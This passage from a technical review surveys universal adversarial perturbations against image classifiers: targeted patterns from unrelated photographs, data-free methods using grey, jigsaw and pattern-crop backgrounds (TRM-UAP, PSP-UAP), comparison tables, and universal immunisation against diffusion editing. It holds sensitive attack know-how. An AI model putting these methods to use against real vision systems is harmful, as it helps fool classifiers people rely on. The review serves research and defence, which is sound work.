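Results for individual labels vary much more. On VGG-19, the "fig" pattern reached a targeted rate of 74.4% with ImageNet photographs, 51.6% with COCO and only 24.3% with Places365. The Places365 pattern still changed the label of 94.3% of images, but mostly to something other than "fig".

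The finding also holds on CIFAR-100, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in 100 classes. On two small ResNets, patterns from unrelated photographs were about as good as patterns from the training set, or slightly better. On VGG-16, they were up to 3 points worse.

The number of photographs matters more than the averages suggest. These are targeted fooling rates on VGG-16, in per cent:

| Number of photographs | ImageNet | Places365 |
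|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66.0 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 78.7 | 53.1 |
| 1,000 | 81.6 | 81.7 |
| All | 82.6 | 83.5 |

Ten ImageNet photographs are enough for a strong attack, but ten from Places365 are almost useless. With 1,000 from either dataset, the difference disappears. An attacker can easily find 1,000 photographs, so needing that many hardly limits the method in practice. But the difference with ten is odd if photographs act only as noise to the pattern.

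The COCO patterns also did well on the ordinary fooling rate, even though the attack has the harder goal of forcing a chosen class. They beat class impressions by 1 to 2 percentage points on AlexNet and GoogLeNet, and by about 20 on the two VGG networks and ResNet-152. The researchers averaged the new method's results over eight target classes instead of reporting the best one, which lowered its score. However, the new method had the advantage of using photographs, which class impressions don't need.

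For untargeted attacks, Zhang and colleagues used a similar loss that lowers the logit of the photograph's true label. It reached 94.3% on VGG-16, 90.1% on ResNet-152 and 88.9% on GoogLeNet, but it needed the original training images. A COCO photograph has no ImageNet label, so the loss can't be computed as written, and Zhang and colleagues therefore tested unrelated photographs only with a fixed target. The network's own prediction could replace the true label, as it does in the DeepFool-based algorithm, so the obstacle may be a practical one.

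### Transfer of the target label

The sea-lion patterns made with COCO fool networks other than their source on 52% of images on average, but they seldom make those networks produce the label "sea lion". A VGG-19 pattern produces it on 44.5% of images on VGG-16, and a VGG-16 pattern on 13.7% of images on VGG-19. The next highest rate is 1.6%, for a ResNet-152 pattern on VGG-16, and most of the others are below 0.2%. About 0.1% of the test images show sea lions, but several rates are as low as 0.01%, so those patterns evidently stop the other network from recognising actual sea lions.

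Other networks mostly don't respond to a sea lion pattern made for one network. This suggests that each pattern contains the features that one network, or one family of networks, uses to recognise the animal, rather than features that all networks use. A person can see sea-lion-like shapes in the magnified patterns, but those shapes are evidently not enough for a network with a different design to recognise a sea lion.

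Later work has raised targeted transfer well above these near-zero rates. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) computed a single pattern from a CLIP model, which can match an image to any label given in words. They used photographs from a larger edition of ImageNet, leaving out the usual 1,000 classes. The loss falls as the pattern moves an image towards the target's name and away from the other labels in CLIP's common space for images and text. Random rotations, shifts and blanked-out patches keep the pattern from relying on details of the one model. On ImageNet networks from seven families, none of them used to make the pattern, it produced the label "hen" on 69.7% of images on average.

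That experiment used a budget of 32/255, more than three times the usual one, and ten expert volunteers found changes of that size largely visible. On CIFAR-10, halving the budget to 16/255 lowered the success rate from 96.3% to 71.1%. How well such a pattern would work on ImageNet at 10/255 remains unclear.

### White, noisy and grey backgrounds

Gaussian noise worked less well than photographs, although it should have worked equally well if photographs literally act as noise. With Gaussian noise in the background, the VGG-19 pattern had an ordinary fooling rate of 33.5% and a targeted rate of zero. With plain white images, the rates were 37.0% and 0.1%.

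Zhang and colleagues investigated both failures by feeding the network the patterns alone. The pattern made from white images contained sea-lion features, and its highest logit was "sea lion". However, it had been made without any other image content to overcome, so it failed when added to a photograph. The pattern made from noise had stripes, and its highest logit was "zebra". The researchers concluded that a targeted attack without the training data needs a set of substitute photographs.

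That turned out to be too strong. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, made targeted universal perturbations from a single uniformly grey image. Their loss is just the negative of the target's logit, and the attack also resizes and pads the image at random during the optimisation. The table shows targeted fooling rates, in per cent, averaged over all 1,000 possible targets:

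| Loss | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | Inception-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 20.1 | 9.2 | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| Target logit | 65.9 | 22.8 | 21.8 | 4.7 |

The 65.9% on VGG-16 is not directly comparable with the 75% from COCO because the budget was 16 instead of 10. Even so, a targeted attack on VGG-16 can succeed without any photographs. The grey image is much less effective on the other three networks.

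The choice of loss matters far more here than it did with photographs. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the target's logit is $p_t - 1$, where $p_t$ is the target's probability, so it shrinks from −0.5 to −0.01 as that probability rises from 50% to 99%. The derivative of the plain logit loss is always −1. On a single grey image the target's probability soon approaches 100%, leaving cross-entropy with almost no gradient, whereas a varied set of photographs always includes some for which the probability is still low. The clamped loss has the same weakness on a plain background because it stops decreasing once the target's logit leads by 10. This may partly explain why the white images failed, though neither paper tested it.

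### Why unrelated photographs work here

On GoogLeNet, the DeepFool-based algorithm's fooling rate fell from 78.9% with ImageNet photographs to 28.17% with scenes from Places-205. The 2020 method fell only from 77.7% to 76.4% when Places365 replaced ImageNet. The supplement compares the two methods and treats the gap as support for the feature view, but the methods also differ in at least their target, loss and optimiser.

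The fixed target is a plausible reason for this. The boundary DeepFool crosses depends on what the photograph shows. With a fixed target such as "sea lion", every photograph moves the pattern towards the same class, whether it shows a kitchen, a canyon or a terrier, so its content has much less influence on the pattern's direction.

The form of the loss probably matters little. With COCO photographs, cross-entropy came within 2 percentage points of the chosen loss on the targeted fooling rate and within 3 on the ordinary fooling rate. However, all four losses in that comparison used a fixed target, and none involved finding the smallest step across a decision boundary.

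The optimiser must account for some of the difference. Each step averages the gradient over 32 photographs, and Adam carries part of that average into the next step, so the effects of features the photographs share build up, while the effects of their peculiarities tend to cancel. DeepFool computes each step from a single photograph. This would explain why mini-batches gave Shafahi and colleagues a stronger attack in general, but not why one method lost 51 points on the wrong photographs and the other lost one.

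Zhang and colleagues did not run two simple experiments that would have separated these causes: a mini-batch attack with no target on Places365, and a DeepFool-based attack with a fixed target on the same images. Their later work suggests that a fixed target isn't essential. According to their survey, they later succeeded with artificial images using a loss based on cosine similarity, which needs neither a target nor true labels.

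Results on CLIP also suggest that the choice of photographs matters little to gradient methods. Huang and colleagues computed patterns with ImageNet or COCO photographs, which averaged 69.2% and 65.4% success respectively across eight classification datasets. The choice of models used to compute a pattern affected its success and appearance far more than the choice of photographs. However, CLIP learns from captioned web images, so neither dataset was its training data, as the "right" dataset was in the earlier experiments.

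The supplement's comparison misleadingly lists GD-UAP's 71.44% on GoogLeNet as a result with substitute photographs, but Mopuri and colleagues got that figure with noise images. It therefore doesn't measure how well GD-UAP works with photographs from another dataset.

### Features and geometry

In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations are Not Bugs, They are Features*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) state that the perturbation is itself a feature, independent of the image under attack. They contrast this with Jetley and colleagues' view that perturbations act like features because they exploit directions in which the decision boundary is strongly curved.

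The two views overlap more than this suggests. For an image $x$ with label $c$, a small pattern $v$ changes the gap between the target's logit and the current one roughly as follows:

$$z_t(x+v)-z_c(x+v) \approx z_t(x)-z_c(x) + \big(\nabla z_t(x)-\nabla z_c(x)\big)\cdot v.$$

Near the boundary between $c$ and $t$, the vector in brackets is perpendicular to that boundary. A pattern that raises the target's logit on most images therefore points across the target's boundary from most of them. Saying that the pattern contains sea-lion features can be another way of saying that the boundaries of the sea-lion class have similar orientations near most images.

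The feature view adds to the geometric one. In the flat model, the sign that works may differ from image to image. With a fixed target among 1,000 labels, about 99.9% of test images start on the same side, outside the target class, so the same sign can work for nearly all of them. Patterns made without a target also tend to send images to a few dominant labels, so the same reasoning may apply to these patterns.

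Zhang and colleagues also argue that an attack doesn't need to exploit the curvature of the decision boundary. Their results show only that an attacker doesn't need to search for that curvature. The DeepFool-based algorithm doesn't search for it either, yet Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found strong curvature along the perturbations it produces. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure the curvature along their own perturbations, so their experiments don't rule out the geometric explanation.

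Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, tested the feature view more directly, on a ten-class selection from ImageNet. They cut 64 random patches out of each targeted pattern and tested each one separately. The patches that most often produced the target label were also the ones in which a person could best recognise the class, such as a patch showing a bird's head. Universal perturbations also kept part of their effect when shifted sideways or upwards, while single-image perturbations fell to chance level after a shift of more than eight pixels. One would expect both results from a pattern that contains recognisable features.

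Universal perturbations look more like the target class to people than single-image perturbations do, but a further experiment suggests that they contain less information that helps a network classify normal images. Park and colleagues gave each training image a random new label, added a perturbation aimed at that label, and trained a fresh network on the result. Only the perturbations linked the images to their labels, so the network's accuracy on normal test images measures how much of this information they contain. Training with single-image perturbations gave 74.5% accuracy and training with universal ones gave 23.2%, where guessing would give 10%. Universal perturbations also transferred less well to other networks. Part of the accuracy gap may arise because a network can memorise a pattern that recurs on many images more easily than a different perturbation on every image.

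*Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2023) uses the feature view in an attack on single images. The attack makes the perturbation's features dominate those of the photograph by requiring the perturbed image and random crops of it to produce similar features. This raised targeted transfer by 12% over earlier attacks.

It is less clear why a pattern limited to 4% of the pixel range dominates a whole photograph. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues argue that this happens because networks are highly sensitive to fine, high-frequency detail, and a faint pattern can contain a lot of it. That fits poorly with the experiments of Liu and colleagues, in which favouring fine detail made their patterns weaker.

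The claim that photographs act as noise has less support than the claim that patterns carry features. It fits what happens when someone adds a finished targeted pattern to a typical photograph, but not the optimisation, where training on actual noise fails and ten ImageNet photographs work far better than ten photographs of scenes. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained patterns with no target on photographs from a single class. These worked almost as well as patterns trained on all classes, but the dominant label changed with the class used. This suggests that the photographs influence which features a pattern acquires when it has no fixed target.

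## Artificial images in place of photographs (2021–2026)

The 2020 method worked with photographs from an unrelated dataset, but it needed about 1,000 of them, and noise could not replace them. Zhang and colleagues then looked for artificial images that would work better than noise. In 2021 they made jigsaw images, which are patchworks of smooth regions, and used them to compute patterns that fooled five ImageNet networks on an average of 84% of images. TRM-UAP raised the average to 86% in 2023, and PSP-UAP raised it to 90% in 2025.

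### A loss that needs no labels

The untargeted loss from 2020 lowers the logit of the photograph's true label. An artificial image has no true label, so the 2021 loss compares the network's full list of logits with and without the pattern:

$$L(v) = \cos\big(z(x),\,z(x+v)\big) = \frac{z(x)\cdot z(x+v)}{\|z(x)\|_2\,\|z(x+v)\|_2}.$$

The cosine is 1 if the two lists are proportional and 0 if they are at right angles, and the optimiser minimises it. Suppose a photograph has the logits (3, 1, 0, 0) for four labels. A pattern that changes them to (1, 0, 1, 4) lowers the cosine to 0.22, while one that doubles them to (6, 2, 0, 0) leaves it at 1. An activation loss could improve with this doubling, although the label stays the same. The cosine also can't fall below −1, so a few images can't dominate the average, and the loss needs no cap.

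The rest of the procedure follows the 2020 method, except that it clips each value to the budget instead of rescaling the whole pattern. With ImageNet photographs, the new method fooled all five networks slightly more often than the 2020 loss did with true labels. Zhang and colleagues also tried the reverse, making the logits for the perturbed image as similar as possible to those for the pattern alone. That lowered the fooling rate on ResNet-152 from 90.2% to 80.2%. Combining the two losses also worked less well than using the first alone.

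The method works with very few photographs. With 64 of them, rotated, cropped and flipped at random, it fooled VGG-16 on 96.0% of images and VGG-19 on 94.9%. The singular-vector method reached 52% and 60% with the same number. Heavy cropping often leaves the main object unrecognisable, which could be a problem for a loss based on true labels, but this loss doesn't use them.

### Jigsaw images

Zhang and colleagues wanted their artificial images, like photographs, to have mostly similar neighbouring pixels and to vary in frequency, meaning how fine their detail is. A jigsaw image consists of smooth regions, and using more, smaller pieces raises its frequency. A jigsaw with a single piece is a flat colour, and one with a piece per pixel resembles noise.

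The next table shows white-box fooling rates, in per cent, for the cosine loss with different backgrounds:

| Background | AlexNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 82.6 | 72.3 | 64.4 | 40.3 | 47.2 | 61.4 |
| Flat colours | 80.0 | 81.3 | 79.5 | 39.9 | 29.9 | 62.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 89.5 | 76.1 | 75.4 | 48.7 | 49.9 | 67.9 |
| Jigsaws, one frequency | 89.1 | 85.6 | 80.9 | 78.6 | 62.9 | 79.4 |
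| Jigsaws, varying frequency | 91.1 | 89.5 | 86.8 | 87.6 | 65.4 | 84.1 |
| ImageNet photographs | 96.5 | 97.4 | 96.4 | 90.5 | 90.2 | 94.2 |

Jigsaws of a single frequency beat Gaussian noise by 11.5 points on average, and varying the frequency adds almost 5 more. The choice of background matters most on GoogLeNet, where the rate rises from 48.7% with Gaussian noise to 87.6% with varied jigsaws. One possible reason is that a network gives nearly the same logits to every noise image, so training only moves the output away from one set of logits. Jigsaws of different frequencies probably produce more varied logits, but the paper does not test this.

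Replacing real photographs with jigsaws lowers the fooling rate by only 3 points on GoogLeNet and 5 on AlexNet (from 96.5% to 91.07%), but by 25 on ResNet-152 (from 90.2% to 65.35%). The average rate with jigsaws is 1.6 points higher than the original DeepFool-based algorithm's, and Zhang and colleagues describe this as comparable performance without the training data. On ResNet-152, however, the rate with jigsaws is 19 points lower. Jigsaws also beat class impressions by 10 points on average, and an attacker can generate them during the run instead of optimising thousands of images beforehand.

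This method is easier to call data-free than most others that draw their own images. It stops after a fixed number of steps, and the published procedure uses no held-out photographs to choose a pattern. Photographs did play an indirect role, because the researchers compared the different backgrounds on ImageNet's validation images.

The jigsaw patterns are sensitive to image size. One computed on VGG-16 at 224 × 224 pixels fooled the network on 89.5% of images of that size, but on only 54% to 65% when images and pattern were larger or smaller. Resizing the pattern at random during the optimisation raised the rates at other sizes to between 62% and 72%, but lowered the rate at the original size to 86.2%. It also improved transfer to other networks, raising the fooling rate from 49.0% to 57.0% on GoogLeNet and from 38.4% to 44.3% on ResNet-152.

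Zhang and colleagues also tried a checkerboard of 2-by-2-pixel squares, which requires neither images nor a network to make. With a budget of about 26, more than two and a half times the usual one, it reduced the average accuracy of eight ImageNet networks to 25.3%, compared with 67.3% for uniform noise with the same budget. Accuracy under the checkerboard ranged from 2.3% on MobileNet v2, a small network for phones, to 50.5% on SENet. Most networks classify the checkerboard on its own as "window screen", one of the classes they were trained on.

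### Why most images get the same label

On VGG-16, the pattern computed with the cosine loss made the network label 90.1% of test images "brain coral". Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had guessed that such dominant labels occupy large regions of image space. Zhang and colleagues argue that "brain coral" would then have to occupy more space than the other 999 labels together, and random noise should often produce that label. When they added random noise that changed 42.7% of labels, only 50 of the 50,000 images were labeled "brain coral", no more than the number of brain-coral photographs in the set.

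The experiments with photographs from a single class also count against large regions, because the dominant label changed with the class. In the supplement by Zhang and colleagues, photographs of carbonara gave the dominant label "brain coral", quilts gave "candle", tow trucks gave "dome" and Sussex spaniels gave "timber wolf". Repeated runs with the same class mostly gave the same label. Patterns computed from quilts alone still fooled the five networks on 77.6% to 93.2% of images.

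Their explanation is that the pattern overrides the photograph inside the network. When they fed VGG-16 the pattern alone, the order of the highest logits almost exactly matched that of the average logits for perturbed images. The network's response to a perturbed image was closer to its response to the photograph in the first few layers, but closer to its response to the pattern in most later layers. The pattern's influence on the logits also grew during the optimisation, along with the fooling rate.

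This explains why one label dominates once the pattern exists, but not why an untargeted loss leads to that label. The argument against large regions is also weakened by its assumptions that a label's share of the results is proportional to the size of its region and has no other cause. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they added these assumptions themselves. In the audio experiments of Vadillo and colleagues, some labels dominated more readily than others, so the shape of the network's regions may still matter alongside the choice of images.

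Some photographs resist almost every pattern. Two patterns computed on VGG-16 in separate runs left 1,282 and 1,307 of the 50,000 labels unchanged. These two sets shared 1,028 images, compared with about 34 expected by chance. The overlap also appeared across networks, with 2,749 images resisting both the ResNet-152 pattern on ResNet-152 and the GoogLeNet pattern on GoogLeNet, compared with about 460 expected by chance. In a preliminary check, the resistant images tended to have more edges and repeated detail. Such images may produce a response strong enough to compete with the pattern's.

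### TRM-UAP: positive and negative activations

In TRM-UAP, Liu and colleagues kept the jigsaw images but returned to disturbing the network's inner layers, as Fast Feature Fool had done. Earlier activation losses count only positive outputs, so they give the optimiser no gradient for a unit whose output is negative, even if a small increase would activate it.

TRM-UAP adds a term for the negative outputs. For an artificial image $x$, it maximises

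$$\sum_{i=1}^{l'}\log\|C_i^{+}(x+v)\|_2 \;-\; \alpha\sum_{i=1}^{l''}\log\|C_i^{-}(x+v)\|_2,$$

where $C_i^{+}$ contains the positive outputs of convolutional layer $i$ and $C_i^{-}$ the negative ones. With $\alpha = 1$ and the same layers in both sums, each layer contributes the logarithm of the ratio between the two norms. The first term strengthens units that are already active. The second moves negative outputs towards zero, and those that cross it then benefit from the first term too. If the first sum covers all layers and the second sum disappears, the formula reduces to the GD-UAP loss.

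The limits $l'$ and $l''$ exclude the deepest layers, hence the "truncation" in the method's name. The two limits can differ, as on AlexNet and ResNet-152, where the second sum leaves out the last 80% of layers, more than the first sum does. Both limits and the weight $\alpha$ are set separately for each network, and $\alpha$ ranges from 0.5 for VGG-19 to 1.5 for ResNet-152.

Liu and colleagues found that the optimisation has difficulty converging if the artificial images are complex at the start, so they begin with low-contrast noise and jigsaws of a few large pieces. They then gradually increase the spread of the noise and the number of pieces in the jigsaws. A filter blurs the joins between the pieces to make the jigsaws look more like photographs.

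The fairest test of the new loss compares TRM-UAP with the researchers' own rerun of GD-UAP under the same conditions. TRM-UAP raised the white-box fooling rate by only 4 to 8 points on AlexNet and the two VGG networks, but from 46.0% to 67.5% on ResNet-152 and from 45.9% to 85.3% on GoogLeNet. Removing the negative term from the ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet patterns lowered fooling rates by roughly 8 to 18 points. Both changes therefore seem useful, mainly for deep networks. TRM-UAP beats Zhang and colleagues' older method by only 2 points on average, and trails it by 2 points on GoogLeNet.

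To examine the role of depth, Liu and colleagues computed one pattern from the first 80% of VGG-16's layers and another from the last 20%. When the network was given the first pattern alone, its highest logit was for "theater curtain", which was also the dominant label for perturbed images. For the second pattern alone, the highest logit was for "obelisk", but the dominant label for perturbed images was "brass". Liu and colleagues conclude that shallow layers are better for transferable attacks, though the comparison concerns labels on one network and doesn't measure transfer. The second pattern is an exception to the account by Zhang and colleagues, because its own label didn't become the dominant one.

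TRM-UAP is less strictly data-free than the method it builds on. It measures the fooling rate on a "surrogate dataset" at regular intervals to decide when to stop. The paper doesn't name this dataset or say which images the researchers used to choose the three settings for each network.

### What attackers with photographs could do by then

Methods with access to ImageNet had also improved. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbation by Adversarial Example* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) introduced AT-UAP, which combines single-image attacks with a universal one. It has one version for attackers with training data and another for attackers without. With ImageNet photographs, its average white-box fooling rate over the five networks was 94.9%.

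In *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023) reached 95.9% with SGA-UAP, using 10,000 ImageNet training images. They started from a weakness of the mini-batch method by Shafahi and colleagues, which keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. If the gradient for one pixel value is 0.70 in one step and −0.01 in the next, the two steps cancel, although the first gradient was 70 times larger. Large batches make the gradient steadier but, the researchers argue, also lead to patterns that fit the training images too closely.

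For ResNet-152, SGA-UAP takes 100 trial steps with small batches of 10 images drawn from a large batch of 250. It then adds up the gradients from these steps, discards the trial pattern, and moves the real pattern one step in the direction of the sum. In the example, the sum for that pixel value would be 0.69, so the larger gradient determines the direction.

### PSP-UAP: a pattern as its own training image

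Lee and colleagues found a source of training images in the pattern itself. They computed a pattern on DenseNet-121, which classified the whole pattern as "safe". When they cut out parts and enlarged them, the network classified some as "brain coral", "puck" or "slot". An unfinished pattern therefore already contains a variety of things that the network responds to, whereas noise contains very little.

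PSP-UAP, named after its "pseudo-semantic prior", uses such crops as substitutes for photographs:

1. Start with random values within the budget.
2. Generate a noise image and add the current pattern to it.
3. Cut ten random regions out of the result and enlarge each to full size. These are the training samples $x_1, \dots, x_{10}$.
4. Add the current pattern to each sample again, this time at its normal size.
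5. Apply a randomly chosen transformation $T$: a rotation of up to 6°, a change of scale by a factor between 0.8 and 4, or a shuffle of the image's four quarters.
6. Give more weight to samples on which the pattern has had little effect.
7. Update the pattern to increase the activations, clip it to the budget, and apply GD-UAP's rescaling rule.
8. Repeat from step 2 for up to 10,000 steps. Measure the fooling rate at intervals, and stop early if it no longer improves.

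Steps 2 to 4 use the pattern both as part of the background and as the perturbation, so the training samples change as the pattern changes. The noise images also progress from simple to complex, as in TRM-UAP.

The weight in step 6 comes from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one list of probabilities is from another:

$$w_n = \frac{1}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_n\,\|\,Q_n)}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_j P_j \log\frac{P_j}{Q_j}.$$

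$P_n$ contains the network's probabilities for the transformed sample without the added pattern, and $Q_n$ contains its probabilities with the pattern. Suppose there are two labels and $P_n$ is (0.9, 0.1). If the pattern changes the probabilities to (0.8, 0.2), the divergence is 0.037 and the weight is 27. If it reverses them to (0.1, 0.9), the divergence is 1.76 and the weight is 0.57. A temperature setting softens the probabilities first, which makes the weights less extreme.

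The complete loss is

$$\text{Loss}(v) = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{l}\log\Big(w_n\,\|A_i\big(T(x_n+v)\big)\|_2\Big), \qquad N = 10,$$

where $A_i$ is the activation of layer $i$, and $l$ again excludes some of the deepest layers in certain networks. The printed formula can't produce the weighting that the researchers describe. A constant factor inside a logarithm doesn't affect the gradient, so $w_n$ would do nothing. If the gradient also passed through $w_n$, it would reward smaller changes in the probabilities, which is the opposite of the aim. The weight presumably belongs in front of the logarithm, since reweighting did change the fooling rates in the experiments.

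### Fooling rates and transfer

These are white-box fooling rates, in per cent, with a budget of 10. Only SGA-UAP uses real photographs to compute its gradients:

| Method | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine loss with jigsaws | 91.07 | 87.57 | 89.48 | 86.81 | 65.35 | 84.06 |
| AT-UAP, data-free version | 96.66 | 82.60 | 94.50 | 92.85 | 73.15 | 87.95 |
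| TRM-UAP | 93.53 | 85.32 | 94.30 | 91.35 | 67.46 | 86.39 |
| PSP-UAP | 91.77 | 81.43 | 96.26 | 94.65 | 85.65 | 89.95 |
| SGA-UAP | 97.43 | 92.12 | 98.36 | 97.69 | 94.04 | 95.93 |

PSP-UAP leads the data-free methods because of its result on ResNet-152, where it beats the next best by 12.5 points. It has the lowest rate of the five methods on GoogLeNet and the second lowest on AlexNet. On every network, an attacker who has the target's weights still does better with photographs than without them.

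For transfer, Lee and colleagues computed a pattern on one network and averaged its fooling rates over all five, including the source:

| Source network | TRM-UAP | PSP-UAP | SGA-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 54.14 | 71.52 | 62.05 |
| VGG-16 | 69.38 | 75.65 | 69.27 |
| VGG-19 | 64.17 | 72.81 | 70.37 |
| ResNet-152 | 65.81 | 79.28 | 74.09 |
| GoogLeNet | 72.78 | 72.39 | 75.90 |

With ResNet-152 as the source, PSP-UAP averages 79.28%, compared with 74.09% for SGA-UAP, which used 10,000 training photographs. Excluding ResNet-152 from the average widens the lead from 5 to almost 9 points, because photographs help most on the source network. A pattern made without photographs can therefore transfer better to other networks than one made with them.

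Patterns computed on GoogLeNet are the exception. SGA-UAP's do better than PSP-UAP's by 3.5 points overall and by almost 2 on the other four networks. TRM-UAP's have a slightly higher overall average than PSP-UAP's, but only because they fool GoogLeNet itself more often.

The TRM-UAP averages depend on whether the rows of the paper's transfer table are target or source networks. The TRM-UAP paper describes them as targets, but Lee and colleagues reprint them as sources, which better fits the pattern of results from other methods. If the rows were targets, TRM-UAP's average for ResNet-152 would be only 52.4%.

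PSP-UAP also beat TRM-UAP on average with each of four other source networks, but some of those margins may overstate its advantage. On MobileNet-v3, the next version of the phone network, TRM-UAP fooled the source on 79.7% of images with a budget of 8 but 73.1% with a budget of 10. A larger budget allows every pattern that a smaller one does, so TRM-UAP could have done better in the second run. PSP-UAP led by 0.2 points with a budget of 8 and by 17 with a budget of 10.

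### Why transformations help here and not with noise

Attacks on single images often rotate, rescale or rearrange the image during the optimisation, which makes the perturbation less specific to one network. When GD-UAP and TRM-UAP used plain noise, such transformations lowered their average fooling rates. When Lee and colleagues replaced the noise with crops of the pattern, the rates rose well above the original ones. Both methods did best with the crops, the transformations and the reweighting together.

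The researchers attribute this to the "semantic" content of the crops. That is plausible, since rotating a shape gives the network something new to respond to, which rotating noise does not. But enlarged crops also contain larger and smoother shapes than noise does, a difference that had already made jigsaws better than noise. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this difference from that of recognisable content.

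The components don't help in every case. Crops made little difference on AlexNet, and reweighting alone lowered some fooling rates for patterns from VGG-19 and Inception-v3. Transformations sometimes reduced white-box fooling rates while improving transfer. Lee and colleagues suspect the loss function is partly responsible, because it includes the early layers, whose activations change most when an image is rotated or rescaled.

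### How far PSP-UAP is data-free

The images that supply the gradients are random noise, but the claim that the patterns come only from noise does not hold for the whole procedure. The researchers used 1,000 ImageNet training images to choose the ranges of the transformations and the number of crops. They also chose the layers and the temperature separately for each network, and the algorithm checks the fooling rate as it runs.

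These choices probably account for only a small part of the results. When every network used the same temperature, the average for ResNet-152 patterns fell from 79.3% to 77.2%. Fooling rates were also stable across most transformation ranges, except when the largest scale was extreme. An attacker without ImageNet could probably come close to the published rates, but Lee and colleagues did not test settings chosen entirely without photographs.

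The choice of network is a more serious limit. A PSP-UAP pattern made on ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network from 2022, fooled that network on 86.6% of images. DeiT3 is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and compares them with one another. A PSP-UAP pattern made on DeiT3 fooled it on only 9.5% of images, about the rate for random noise on the older networks. TRM-UAP did worse on DeiT3, at 6.7%. Lee and colleagues note that both methods were designed for convolutional networks.

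Defences also reduce the effect. After JPEG compression, the pattern made from ResNet-152 fooled that network on 58.6% of images instead of 85.7%. It fooled two networks trained on adversarial images only 19.8% and 13.1% of the time. Research on data-free attacks has continued with other approaches, including the one in Yan and Tian's *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*.

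### Jigsaws for protecting photographs

The same kind of training can also help protect photographs from editing. Diffusion models, which produce pictures by removing noise step by step, can edit a photograph according to a written instruction. "Immunisation" methods add a faint perturbation to the photograph that makes such edits fail. Most compute a new perturbation for each photograph, which took between 8 and 212 seconds on a graphics processor in one comparison. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same perturbation for all photographs.

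The pattern makes the editing model treat every photograph as a picture of something else, such as a tiger. It targets the model's cross-attention layers, which combine information from the text and the image. If $\mathrm{CA}_i$ is the output of the $i$-th such layer, $x^*$ a picture of a tiger and $t^*$ the word "tiger", the loss is

$$L(v) = \sum_i \big\|\mathrm{CA}_i(x+v,\,t^*) - \mathrm{CA}_i(x^*,\,t^*)\big\|_2^2.$$

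The full method uses 10,000 captioned photographs and adds a second loss that moves the outputs away from those for the original photograph and its caption. The data-free version omits this loss and replaces the photographs with TRM-UAP's blurred jigsaws, again starting with simple ones and moving to complex ones. It still needs one picture of the target, which the researchers generated with the image model Stable Diffusion.

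They tested the patterns on 500 generated pictures with a budget of 10. One score measures how similar the edited picture is to the original, according to CLIP. The other, LPIPS, measures how different the edit looks from an edit of the unprotected picture. Good protection lowers the first and raises the second:

| Protection | Similarity to original | Difference from normal edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.744 | – |
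| First loss, jigsaws | 0.685 | 0.557 |
| First loss, photographs | 0.680 | 0.585 |
| Both losses, photographs | 0.673 | 0.606 |

With the same loss, jigsaws achieve over 90% of the reduction in similarity that photographs do. On both scores, the data-free pattern performs about as well as the full method with 100 photographs. Its similarity score also falls within the range of 0.662 to 0.705 for three methods that compute a separate perturbation for each picture, although those methods had a budget of 16.

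The protection is easy to weaken. For the full method, JPEG compression raised the similarity score from 0.673 to 0.698, and adding noise and then enlarging the picture with another model raised it to 0.723. A fixed pattern also creates a risk that separate perturbations avoid, because anyone who obtains the pattern can subtract it from every photograph that contains it. Lee and colleagues respond that their method can produce many different patterns, even for the same target. The choice of target matters too, because a tiger pattern can fail to protect a picture of a bear, and a pattern based on the footballer Ronaldo can fail on a picture of Ronaldo.

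## How far the published results can be compared

The table below lists the main methods. Its last two columns give white-box fooling rates, in per cent, on ImageNet's validation images with an ℓ∞ budget of 10. The rates come from each method's own paper, except those for AT-UAP and SGA-UAP, which come from Lee and colleagues. A dash marks a missing rate or no known extra data.

| Method | Year | Aim of the optimisation | Input | Other data | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 |
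|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool-based | 2016 | Cross each image's nearest boundary | 10,000 ImageNet photographs | – | 78.3 | 84.0 |
| Singular vectors | 2017 | Disturb one hidden layer | 64 ImageNet photographs | Validation images, to choose the layer | 52 | – |
| Fast Feature Fool | 2017 | Excite the convolutional layers | Pattern alone | 1,000 held-out images | 47.1 | – |
| GD-UAP, no prior | 2018 | Excite the convolutional layers | Pattern alone | 1,000 PASCAL VOC images | 45.5 | 29.8 |
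| GD-UAP, range prior | 2018 | Excite the convolutional layers | Gaussian noise | Training mean, 1,000 PASCAL VOC images | 63.1 | 37.3 |
| Class impressions | 2018 | Lower the probability of the current label | Images made from the network | – | 71.6 | 60.7 |
| PD-UA | 2019 | Excite filters, keep a texture | Pattern alone | Photographs from another dataset, to track progress | 53.1 | 53.5 |
| PD-UA with noise | 2019 | Excite filters, keep a texture | Gaussian noise | The same, and the training mean | 70.7 | 46.4 |
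| Random source images | 2020 | Raise one chosen logit | COCO photographs | – | 92.2 | 79.9 |
| Cosine loss | 2021 | Change the list of logits | Jigsaw images | – | 89.5 | 65.4 |
| AT-UAP, data-free | 2022 | Combine single-image and universal attacks | Random noise | – | 94.5 | 73.2 |
| TRM-UAP | 2023 | Raise positive and shrink negative activations | Noise and jigsaw images | Surrogate images, to decide when to stop | 94.3 | 67.5 |
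| SGA-UAP | 2023 | Change labels, using summed gradients | 10,000 ImageNet photographs | – | 98.4 | 94.0 |
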